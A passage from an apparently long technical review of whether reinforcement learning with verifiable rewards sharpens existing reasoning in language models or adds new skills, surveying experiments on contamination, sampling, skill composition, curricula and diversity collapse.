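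Another possibility is that the model had seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results like these to such contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that none of its own training datasets are listed as sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have seen the test questions in *Spurious Rewards*. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for network layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats any question the model got wrong before training and right afterward as leaked, which assumes much of what it needed to show.

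Shao and colleagues' own AIME results suggest contamination, although each contest has only 30 problems. On the 2024 contest, rewarding wrong answers and rewarding at random each raised scores by 10.2 points. On the 2025 contest, which took place after the models' training data ended, the rewards not based on correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage.

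Some of the gain may also reflect a poor starting score for the base model. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that even irrelevant text sometimes greatly improved its performance. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed this paper among others, argue that researchers claiming better reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats its base model when the base model's prompt includes a few worked examples, which are easy to add.

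Whatever the mechanism, random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so this model could make most of its gain on MATH-500 without learning any new skill. The result doesn't extend far beyond the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues trained two OLMo models with the same set of rewards, and both improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. Many studies on both sides of the debate use Qwen models, so their results are a poor guide to how much other models learn.

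### Getting the gains without training

A more direct test is to sharpen the base model's distribution over answers without changing the model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by drawing answers with a probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the base model's probability for the whole answer and α = 4. This makes likely answers much more likely.

Lowering the temperature differs from sharpening whole answers because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with token A 40% of the time, which always leads to the same answer, and with token B 60% of the time, which leads to three different answers with a probability of 20% each. Sharpening whole answers with α = 4 raises the probability of the answer that starts with A to 84%. Sharpening token by token with the same α lowers it to 16%, because B is the more likely first token.

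Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution. Their algorithm writes a block of 192 tokens, then repeatedly picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities the base model assigns to the two versions. The process generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a method with comparable accuracy that is 7 to 40 times faster.

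The results, in percent on the first attempt, vary a lot between models and benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ran the same algorithm on newer models:

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature or top choice only | Sharpened whole answers | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 (Karan and Du) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (Karan and Du) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
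| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 (Zhang and colleagues) | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Lowering the sampling temperature alone produced two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 (Karan and Du's first row, third column). On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Karan and Du's method even beat the model trained with reinforcement learning, but that model had trained only on math.

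On AIME, sharpening gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling and trailed the trained models by 5 to 14 points. The algorithm has more difficulty with long answers, which may explain part of the shortfall. The share of Qwen3-4B's AIME responses that ended without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more responses became repetitive. So these experiments don't rule out that exact sharpening would do better. But nobody has yet reproduced the effect of RLVR on the harder problems by favoring responses that are already likely under the base model.

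### Looking inside the model

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for signs of learning in the activations of OLMo-2-1B, using 13 snapshots taken 200 steps apart during its reinforcement learning. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions to grade-school problems, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the activations. If training taught the model to notice mistakes, the classifiers should have done better on later snapshots.

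Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not its reasoning. The technique they used scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same technique distinguished early snapshots of the model from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but performed near chance at the reasoning steps.

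However, there was little improvement to explain, since pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. The first snapshot came after 200 training steps, so the study has no measurement of the model before reinforcement learning. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, which Bangera and Gupta take as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That is a gain of three problems out of 128, and a gain in solvable problems would suggest expansion more than sharpening. The study shows that one small model's representation of arithmetic errors stayed stable, but the model may have learned something else.

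### Likely steps and unlikely solutions

Even if everything a trained model writes was already possible for its base model, it may not follow that training added no ability. Yue and colleagues tried to show that the trained model's solutions were not just possible but likely, using perplexity:

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer y, and P is the base model's probability for each token given everything before it. A low perplexity means that the base model assigns the typical token a high probability. For each of two AIME problems, the researchers generated 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained model. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers. The researchers concluded that the base model was already likely to produce such answers.

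Two problems are a small sample. Perplexity is also an average per token, so it doesn't measure the relevant quantity, which is the total probability of all the answers that would work. A 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 1 in 10^79, but that alone means little, because any particular long text is about as improbable, including the base model's own output.

Suppose a task requires n decisions in a row, that the base model gets each one right with the same probability, and that it can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing is that probability raised to the power n:

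| Decisions | 90% reliable at each | 99% reliable at each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 37% |
| 200 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 13% |

The base model usually makes each decision in the 90% column correctly, so training that raises its accuracy to 99% is sharpening by any definition. Yet on a task with 200 such decisions, the base model would fail in any practical number of attempts, while the trained model would succeed about once in eight.

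Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so the odds are rarely this bad. But Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of RLVR depends on a small share of a model's choices. They ran the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B side by side, using the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed on the most likely next token and sampling from the base model otherwise. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, yet this hybrid recovered 90.5% of RLVR's gain in pass@1 on AIME.

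Some of those choices were easy to imitate. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. The rest were harder to imitate because the benefit depended on making the right choice in the right place. Using the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement helped only slightly, and inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule cut accuracy by more than half.

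Changes like these would barely affect an average over thousands of tokens. If the base model gave each token that the trained model supplied a 20% probability, those tokens would raise the perplexity of the whole answer by only about 7%. Most were harmless rewordings, but if ten were essential, the base model would produce all ten about once in 10 million attempts.

The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. Its lead over the trained model suggests that pass@k can understate what a model learns from training. Training may improve a model's choices but also make its attempts less varied, which can hide the improvement when k is large.

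## Evidence that reinforcement learning can add skills

An experiment meant to show that reinforcement learning added a new skill should use a family of related problems. The base model has to fail across the family within a stated, large number of attempts, and the trained model has to solve problems in the family that it wasn't trained on. The researchers must also rule out contamination, because if the solutions were in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning may only have made the model more likely to reproduce them.

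The base model's failure is more convincing when it is tested on a family of similar problems. A model that fails all 128 attempts at one problem could still have a success rate of about 2%, but if it fails all 128 attempts at each of 100 similar problems, its average success rate on the family is probably below 0.023%, or about 1 in 4,300.

Most of the skills in these experiments are new combinations of old ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) defines a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. A new combination should count as a skill if the base model had all the parts but couldn't put them together. Similarly, someone can know every kind of instruction used in a compiler without being able to write a compiler.

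That condition is easy to overlook, because a model can also start solving long problems it used to fail by doing each step more reliably. A good experiment has to show that the base model failed in combining the steps rather than in the individual steps.

### An unfamiliar programming language

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of synthetic programming problems built to test whether training can add skills. The main evidence comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. Players' solutions survived only as images, so the researchers invented a text language for the game and wrote new puzzles. The language's working parts are pullers, which remove a color from the front of the tape and route the robot according to that color, and painters, which add a color to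 the end. The prompt explains the language to the model.

In HAS, one of the 14 families of Manufactoria puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the 100 test problems within 128 attempts.

In a sample that Sun and colleagues published, the base model had the right idea, which was to plan a machine that tracks how much of the sequence it has matched. But the machine rejected the robot at the first mismatch, so it would have accepted only tapes that begin with the sequence. After training, the model's machine returned to the correct earlier state and kept scanning. The model therefore already had the idea of a state machine, and the rewards taught it to build one that works in this language.

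The model learned nothing from ordinary pass/fail rewards on the 742 training problems, because every rollout failed and there were no differences in reward to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward leveled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. They then switched to pass/fail rewards. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then abruptly rose to nearly 100%. The trained model solved all the held-out test problems.

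Sun and colleagues call this grokking, meaning sudden generalization after a long period of apparent stagnation. Some of the abruptness is expected, because when successes are very rare, doubling the success rate roughly doubles the number of groups that provide a signal, so learning accelerates. The model generated about 350,000 rollouts during the plateau, at 768 per step.

The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model on HAS and with the original model on other tasks. Saving successful solutions and reinserting them into later groups made the jump come earlier, but learning was slower afterward. Showing the model its failed test cases also made the jump come earlier, but training was somewhat less stable.

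Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if the puzzles were similar enough. After some basic training, practice on pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for HAS, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about comparing binary numbers did not. Partial credit failed on a harder family, PREPEND, where the program must put colors at the front of the tape even though painters can add them only at the back. The model learned to pass some tests but never produced a full solution.

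To see how far such learning generalizes, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The training set had 6,000 basic problems, each with one complication, such as gravity, a rotating container or several objects. The base model could already solve a few of them, so the team used pass/fail rewards from the start.

| Test problems | Fully solved after training |
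|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| Two complications together, never combined in training | 60–70% |
| Special setups with perfectly periodic motion | Near 0% |

The base model had scored near zero on the combined problems. Sun and colleagues call the periodic setups transformative because they think solving them requires a new approach. In principle, an accurate general simulator would handle them too, so the failure may also mean that the learned programs were less general than their other scores suggest.

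*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier set of math experiments, found that models were much worse at combining skills. Models trained on two skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed when a problem required both. Sun and colleagues suggest that coding skills are easier to combine because a program can merge two modules, whereas a math problem may need a new line of reasoning.

### Composing functions

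Yuan and colleagues tested combination more directly. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string, for example by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers then deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of its own correct solutions, a method called rejection fine-tuning, so that it had to memorize what each name meant.

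In the second stage the model saw only the names. It trained on problems such as func_2(func_16(x)), built from one set of functions, and the researchers tested it on compositions of the others. They compared reinforcement learning on these compositions with two controls:

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
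| Rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on compositions of functions also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two functions at a time.

The first control shows that errors on single functions were not the main problem. That model applied single functions correctly about 90% of the time. If it could also compose them, and its errors were independent, it would have solved about 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function problems. The actual figures would be somewhat lower because some functions produce longer strings. Yuan and colleagues also had another AI model classify the answers to three-function problems. Without reinforcement learning on compositions, more than half the answers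 ignored the composition and over a third misread its structure. After that training, no answer ignored the composition, and the most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

Pass@k results show the same pattern. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found for math. But with five functions, the lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that benchmarks hide this kind of gain when the base model can already solve most of their problems.

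The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. A model fine-tuned on the basic steps of both the string task and Countdown solved about 17% of three-number problems. Adding reinforcement learning on string compositions raised this to 35%, but adding reinforcement learning on single string functions raised it to only about 20%. A model that could compose string functions but had not learned the basic Countdown steps failed completely.

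Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and with tree shapes they had not seen, so they were doing more than extending a familiar pattern. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and still struggled with trees that were deep on the right-hand side.

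Other experiments show that models don't always learn to combine skills. Yuan and colleagues think *OMEGA* had poor results because it left combined problems out of training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports that explanation. It finds that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

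In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result that complicates Yuan and colleagues' findings. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five calculations together. The model improved substantially on these longer chains if the fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not at all if it had included only single calculations, even though the model had the necessary sub-skills. They conclude that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills but doesn't teach that ability from scratch.

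The two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest possible compositions, which their model sometimes solved from the start, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found in three small language models that mastering every step isn't enough if training never samples a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised practice at composition made complete solutions possible, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

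### Learning shortcuts with known pretraining

Researchers can rule out contamination most easily when they control all of the model's training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on chains of symbol replacements, such as ae → c. They then gave it longer strings to reduce to a single symbol. The reward depended only on the final symbol and the format, and each attempt was limited to 256 tokens.

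A model that applied one rule at a time could not solve the harder problems within the limit. The pretrained model solved none of the 16 problems at each of the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step because the rules were known, and they found that the trained model had invented valid shortcuts that combined rules. For example, given the rules ae → c and bc → a, it could replace bae with a in one step. These shortcuts became more common than single-rule steps after roughly 12,500 training iterations. By the end, most of the shortcuts the model used were ones it had discovered earlier.

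Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but leveled off. The resulting model produced plenty of new steps, but many were invalid. Fine-tuning on successes copies everything in a successful attempt, including bad steps that did no harm. GRPO also learns from failures, so steps that are more common in failed attempts become less likely.

This is close to a complete demonstration of expansion, although the token limit accounts for part of the result. The pretrained model might have solved more of the hard problems one rule at a time if it had been allowed longer answers. But the shortcuts were new, since pretraining had contained only single-rule steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After training, the model could produce compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in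 1,024.

### Guessing and checking within one attempt

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, have tried to reconcile the two sides. They agree that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing skills when answers are short (under about 8,192 tokens), the training problems are narrow and the reward is pass/fail. A model can then raise its reward by repeating what already works. They think discovery begins when training rewards the model for chaining basic skills, especially proposing an answer, checking it and trying again.

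This requires the model to be better at checking answers than at producing them. Suppose each guess is wrong with probability f, the guesses are independent, and the model always recognizes a correct one. With m guesses in a single attempt, its chance of success is

1 − f^m

If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right rises to 23% with five guesses and 64% with twenty. Attempts with more guesses are rewarded more often, so training makes them more common. Eventually the model may write long chains of guesses that the base model would almost never have produced. Extra guesses are of little use if the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

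Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, tested this with Llama3.2-3B on two tasks. In Countdown, checking whether an equation hits the target is much easier than finding one that does. Models trained with limits of 512 to 1,024 tokens learned to write longer answers, and they kept improving when given 8 to 16 times as many tokens. The model was bad at checking multiplication of large numbers, and giving it 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy on that task by no more than 2%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on multiplication examples that included checks, reinforcement learning began to work much as it had on Countdown. Those examples came from a stronger model, so the model did not learn to check through reinforcement learning.

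Failed attempts also matter, because lowering the probability of short, wrong answers shifts probability toward longer ones that include checks. When Setlur and colleagues removed the part of the training update that does this, answers became less varied and contained fewer checks.

But a chain of guesses is not necessarily a new skill by the pass@k test. In the simple model above, twenty guesses in one attempt succeed exactly as often as twenty separate attempts with one guess each. Training there only moves the guesses into a single answer, which helps a user who has no verifier but doesn't make any new problem solvable. Real chains can do better, because the language model can learn from one failed guess before making the next. Setlur and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model also improved on its base model's pass@32 on two 2025 math contests. To show that this was more than extra guessing,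 they would have to compare the two models using the same total number of tokens.

### Training for longer

NVIDIA used prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) to test whether training on ordinary math, code and puzzles would add skills if it continued for longer. Long runs tend to become unstable or stop improving. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of itself. NVIDIA periodically replaced the copy with a newer one, so the model could gradually move far from its starting point. The model improved by 14.7% on math, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

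NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that a later version of ProRL, trained for more than 3,000 steps across five domains, made sustained gains in both pass@1 and pass@k. According to Sun and colleagues, the claim that ProRL expands what a model can do rests on a type of two-dimensional letter puzzle that the base model handled poorly. They add that ProRL's training set is so large and varied that it is hard to tell how or why new strategies appeared.

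In Wu and colleagues' count, however, ProRL-1.5B lost more problems than it gained. Both findings can be true if the model learned some kinds of puzzle while forgetting rare solutions elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's progress stalled and sometimes reversed after thousands of training steps. NVIDIA then tried using more rollouts.

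### Supplying a few solutions

When every rollout fails, another option is to show the model how to solve some of the problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in three rounds with each of five models. In each round, the model first attempted every training problem 256 times. The researchers then picked 20 to 43 problems that it solved rarely or never, fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to them, and ran ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Each model saw only about 60 to 100 teacher solutions in total.

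On average across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The results varied widely, as these examples show:

| Model and benchmark | Base, pass@256 | Ordinary RLVR, pass@256 | Curriculum, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 45.6% |
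| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 91.7% | 96.4% | 94.8% |

For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, the curriculum model led at every number of attempts. Ordinary RLVR started to fall behind the base model at 64 or more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

With each model counted separately, the base models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. The curriculum models left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed on 38 that their base models had solved. As in Wu and colleagues' count, some of these gains and losses are probably luck, and the base models would probably have solved some of the 538 if they had been run again.

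Another reason for caution is that the paper gives two different pass@256 scores for the curriculum models in three of the fifteen comparisons, each time 10 points apart. Using the lower scores would cut the average gain to about 7.8 points. Some base scores are also suspiciously low. A Qwen3-8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, far fewer than the older Qwen2.5-7B. This could happen if long answers were cut off before they finished. Cai and colleagues don't state a length limit, but if there was a tight one, training may partly have taught the models to finish within it.

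The study also did not include a model trained on the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning. It shows that a small amount of distillation can make RLVR more productive, but not how much of the expansion came from RLVR.

### Replies from the sharpening side

A skeptic can always argue that the base model would have succeeded with more attempts. This objection is stronger against DELTA than against the other controlled experiments, because DELTA allowed only 128 attempts per problem. Even an average success rate of 1 in 10,000 would be consistent with its result. The failed run with pass/fail rewards is better evidence, since it sampled another 76,800 attempts every 100 steps and learning still didn't start. And if the base model needs hundreds of thousands of attempts to find a solution and the trained model needs one, the two differ in what they can do in practice, even if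 the change is called sharpening.

Skeptics can also object that the training needed help. This objection is strong for the curriculum study, where the teacher's solutions could have introduced the new reasoning. It is weaker for DELTA, where the partial credit came from the same tests as the final reward and measured how close the model was without showing it a solution. Setlur and Kumar describe a similar result in math. On hard problems that a fine-tuned model failed to solve in 256 attempts, rewards for intermediate progress led to many solutions, while rewards for the final answer rarely did. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that pass/fail rewards alone, the most common recipe, often can't teach a model to solve problems on which every rollout fails.

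The strongest objection is that nearly all the clean evidence comes from artificial tasks, which Yuan and colleagues list as a limitation of their own work. Artificial tasks are the best way to exclude contamination, but they are also unusually favorable to learning. A single method solves all 742 HAS training problems, so a lucky success on one helps with all the others. Sun and colleagues warn that in a broad mix of problems, training may return to any one hard problem too rarely for this kind of learning, and that a hard problem can take hundreds or even thousands of steps to learn.

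## What decides whether training sharpens or expands

Training can make some problems solvable for the first time and, in the same run, put others out of reach. Suppose the base model and the trained model each get k attempts at N problems. If only the trained model solves G of them and only the base model solves L of them, then

change in pass@k = (G − L) / N

The change in a model's score after training measures only the questions gained minus the questions lost. Wu and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its base model on one part of LiveBench, a benchmark of varied tasks. Each model solved 12 questions, for a score of 24%, but only 10 of the questions were the same, so training had gained two and lost two.

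Gains also depend on how many questions the base model leaves unsolved. In the same study, ProRL-1.5B-v2, a later version of NVIDIA's long-trained model, gained the ability to solve 48 questions and lost it on 175. Only 9 of the gains were in math, where the base model could already solve 91% of the questions, compared with 62% in other subjects. The model gained a similar share of the questions the base model couldn't solve, 7% in math and 6% in other subjects. As Yuan and colleagues argued, a benchmark that the base model has nearly mastered can hide gains, and it also includes many questions that the model can lose the ability to solve.

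### The edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled everything their models learned from by training small language models (100 million parameters) from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. One such problem is working out how many lions a zoo has from the numbers of other animals. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it needs, and pretraining covered 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

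After pretraining, the model could solve nearly all problems of up to 10 operations within 128 attempts, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems of up to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range they trained on. Training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by 42 points on problems of that length and by about 26 points on problems with 15 to 20, which the model had never trained on. When they trained on 17 to 20 operations, the reward did not improve.

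Zhang, Neubig and Yue call problems with 11 to 14 operations the model's edge of competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They think this explains why studies disagree, since Yue and colleagues tested math and code that pretraining had covered well, while the studies that found new skills used tasks it had barely covered. The gain on 15 to 20 operations is good evidence of expansion in the pass@k sense, though some of it may come from doing each step more reliably. Wang and colleagues argue that new solutions arise this way, as training improves steps the model can already do until whole chains of them succeed.

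Such training has limited reach. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a vision-language model that, before this training, never solved mazes of five or more steps, even with 512 attempts. Training extended its usable range from two steps to about six, but the model was near its limit again at eight steps.

Most training sets mix easy and hard problems, and *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why that can work. The paper analyzes a one-layer transformer that can already perform each single step and only has to learn to chain the steps. If difficulty rises smoothly, progress on short chains makes slightly longer ones solvable, and these provide the next training signal. A large gap in difficulty stalls training on a long plateau, as happened in DELTA. Huang and colleagues saw both patterns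 when they trained models to multiply numbers of increasing length. A better starting model also helps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that training can fail on very simple compositions if the base model is so poor that correct early steps rarely lead to a correct answer.

### How much prior exposure is needed

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested whether models could transfer their skills to a new setting. They pretrained models on zoo problems of every length, plus a small share of two-operation problems about schools. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on equal parts zoo and school problems, with up to 20 operations.

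Models failed to transfer what they knew about zoos when school problems made up none or only 0.1% of their pretraining data. When the share was 1%, which is still about 100 million tokens, they learned to solve even the longest school problems, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

The 1% figure isn't a general threshold. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough when the school problems in pretraining covered every length, and the model improved on school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. When the simplest school problems made up 1% of pretraining, about 10% of the reinforcement learning problems had to be school problems before the model improved much on them.

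Exposure to harder problems mattered as well. The researchers varied the share of pretraining problems near the 10-operation limit and then ran the same reinforcement learning on 11 to 14 operations:

| Share of harder problems in pretraining | 0.1% | 5% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in pass@128 on 15–20 operations (points) | 5.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 18.0 | 25.8 |

The largest gain from reinforcement learning came with the most pretraining exposure, so these figures don't support their conclusion that reinforcement learning adds less as pretraining becomes more thorough. The benefit disappeared only on problems of up to 10 operations, where pass@128 fell slightly in every run.

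### Overtraining and diversity collapse

The losses have a different cause. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises its pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

At k = 256, this rate is 256 when p is zero but less than a trillionth when p is one in eight. More training on a problem that the model already solves in one of eight rollouts therefore adds almost nothing to pass@256. Yet GRPO learns only from groups with at least one success. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls updates on such problems overtraining with respect to pass@256. These updates can still improve pass@1, but they also make the model's attempts more alike. As a result, pass@k at large k falls while pass@1 rises, which researchers call diversity collapse.

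In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs (passes through the training set). Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues then counted gains and losses on 976 held-out problems, with 256 attempts per problem. The last two columns of the table show the share of attempts that were correct for the model that solved the problem.

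| After 20 epochs | Problems | At least 2 correct attempts | At least 5 correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained, of 265 the base model failed | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| Lost, of 711 the base model solved | 152 | 91 | 32 |

Luck accounts for some of these changes. If a problem's success rate never changed and the two models together solved it once in 512 attempts, either model was equally likely to produce that success. With five successes, the chance that the later model produced all of them is about 3%. Luck alone would also produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so the excess of 114 losses is real for this run. The gains are less certain, because 21 of the 38 rest on a single correct attempt. There were 70 gains at epoch 2, so longer training also undid some early progress.

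In a second experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Under GRPO, problems with no successes would produce no update, but here every wrong answer received a penalty, so the model learned by making its failed attempts less likely. The base model could already solve some of these problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually fail all eight rollouts, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

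Their final method gives most weight to problems with no successes and ignores those with four or more. Its pass@256 matched or slightly exceeded the base model's on three benchmarks and was 10 points higher on AIME 2025, a difference of three problems. So the method mostly prevented losses in pass@256. It was also somewhat less reliable than GRPO, with a pass@1 of 37.1% on OlympiadBench compared with 39.6%.

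### How rare solutions disappear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* uses the term "pass@k inversion" for cases where a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model at large k. According to the paper, the losses occur on "boundary problems", which the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. On the hardest of these, most rollout groups contain no correct solution and so provide no training signal, while updates from easier problems keep changing the shared parameters. Those updates can make correct solutions to the hard problems so rare that they stop appearing in rollouts before training has ever rewarded one.

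The experiment's three GRPO training runs on olympiad-level math raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% on average, but lowered its pass@256 slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. On boundary problems, pass@256 fell by 39 points.

To test the explanation, the study gave the frozen base model eight attempts at each training problem. Problems it solved at least once went through ordinary GRPO. For the rest, the only update was a penalty for drifting from the base model. With this protection, pass@256 rose by about 2 points on boundary problems and reached 73.0% overall, and pass@1 rose to 29.0%. The reported number of boundary problems lost fell from 654 to 91. Those counts may be unreliable, because they exceed the paper's totals for all lost problems, which are 201 without protection and 73 with it. The percentages are consistent across all three runs. Results barely changed on problems outside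 the base model's reach, so protection helped the model keep old solutions but not find new ones.

This remedy keeps the model close to its base on the kind of problem that Chen, Zheng and colleagues train on most heavily. Their approach penalizes wrong answers instead. The two are compatible if the trouble is that GRPO gives rare solutions no signal of their own.

Stopping early also helped. In a single run, pass@1 was as high after 300 steps as after 1,000, and the drop on boundary problems was 16 points instead of 39.

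### Primacy bias and forgetting

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes both weak gains and losses to primacy bias, a model's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. Because of this bias, later training mostly improves what the model already does well.

Their most controlled evidence comes from a toy image classifier. They pretrained it on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and used GRPO to reward correct labels. Coverage shrank when they started from the pretrained network but not when they started from random parameters. Training on the rare digits helped until the network began to forget the common ones.

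For language models, they tested whether training had changed the model so little that a straight-line approximation would predict its output:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

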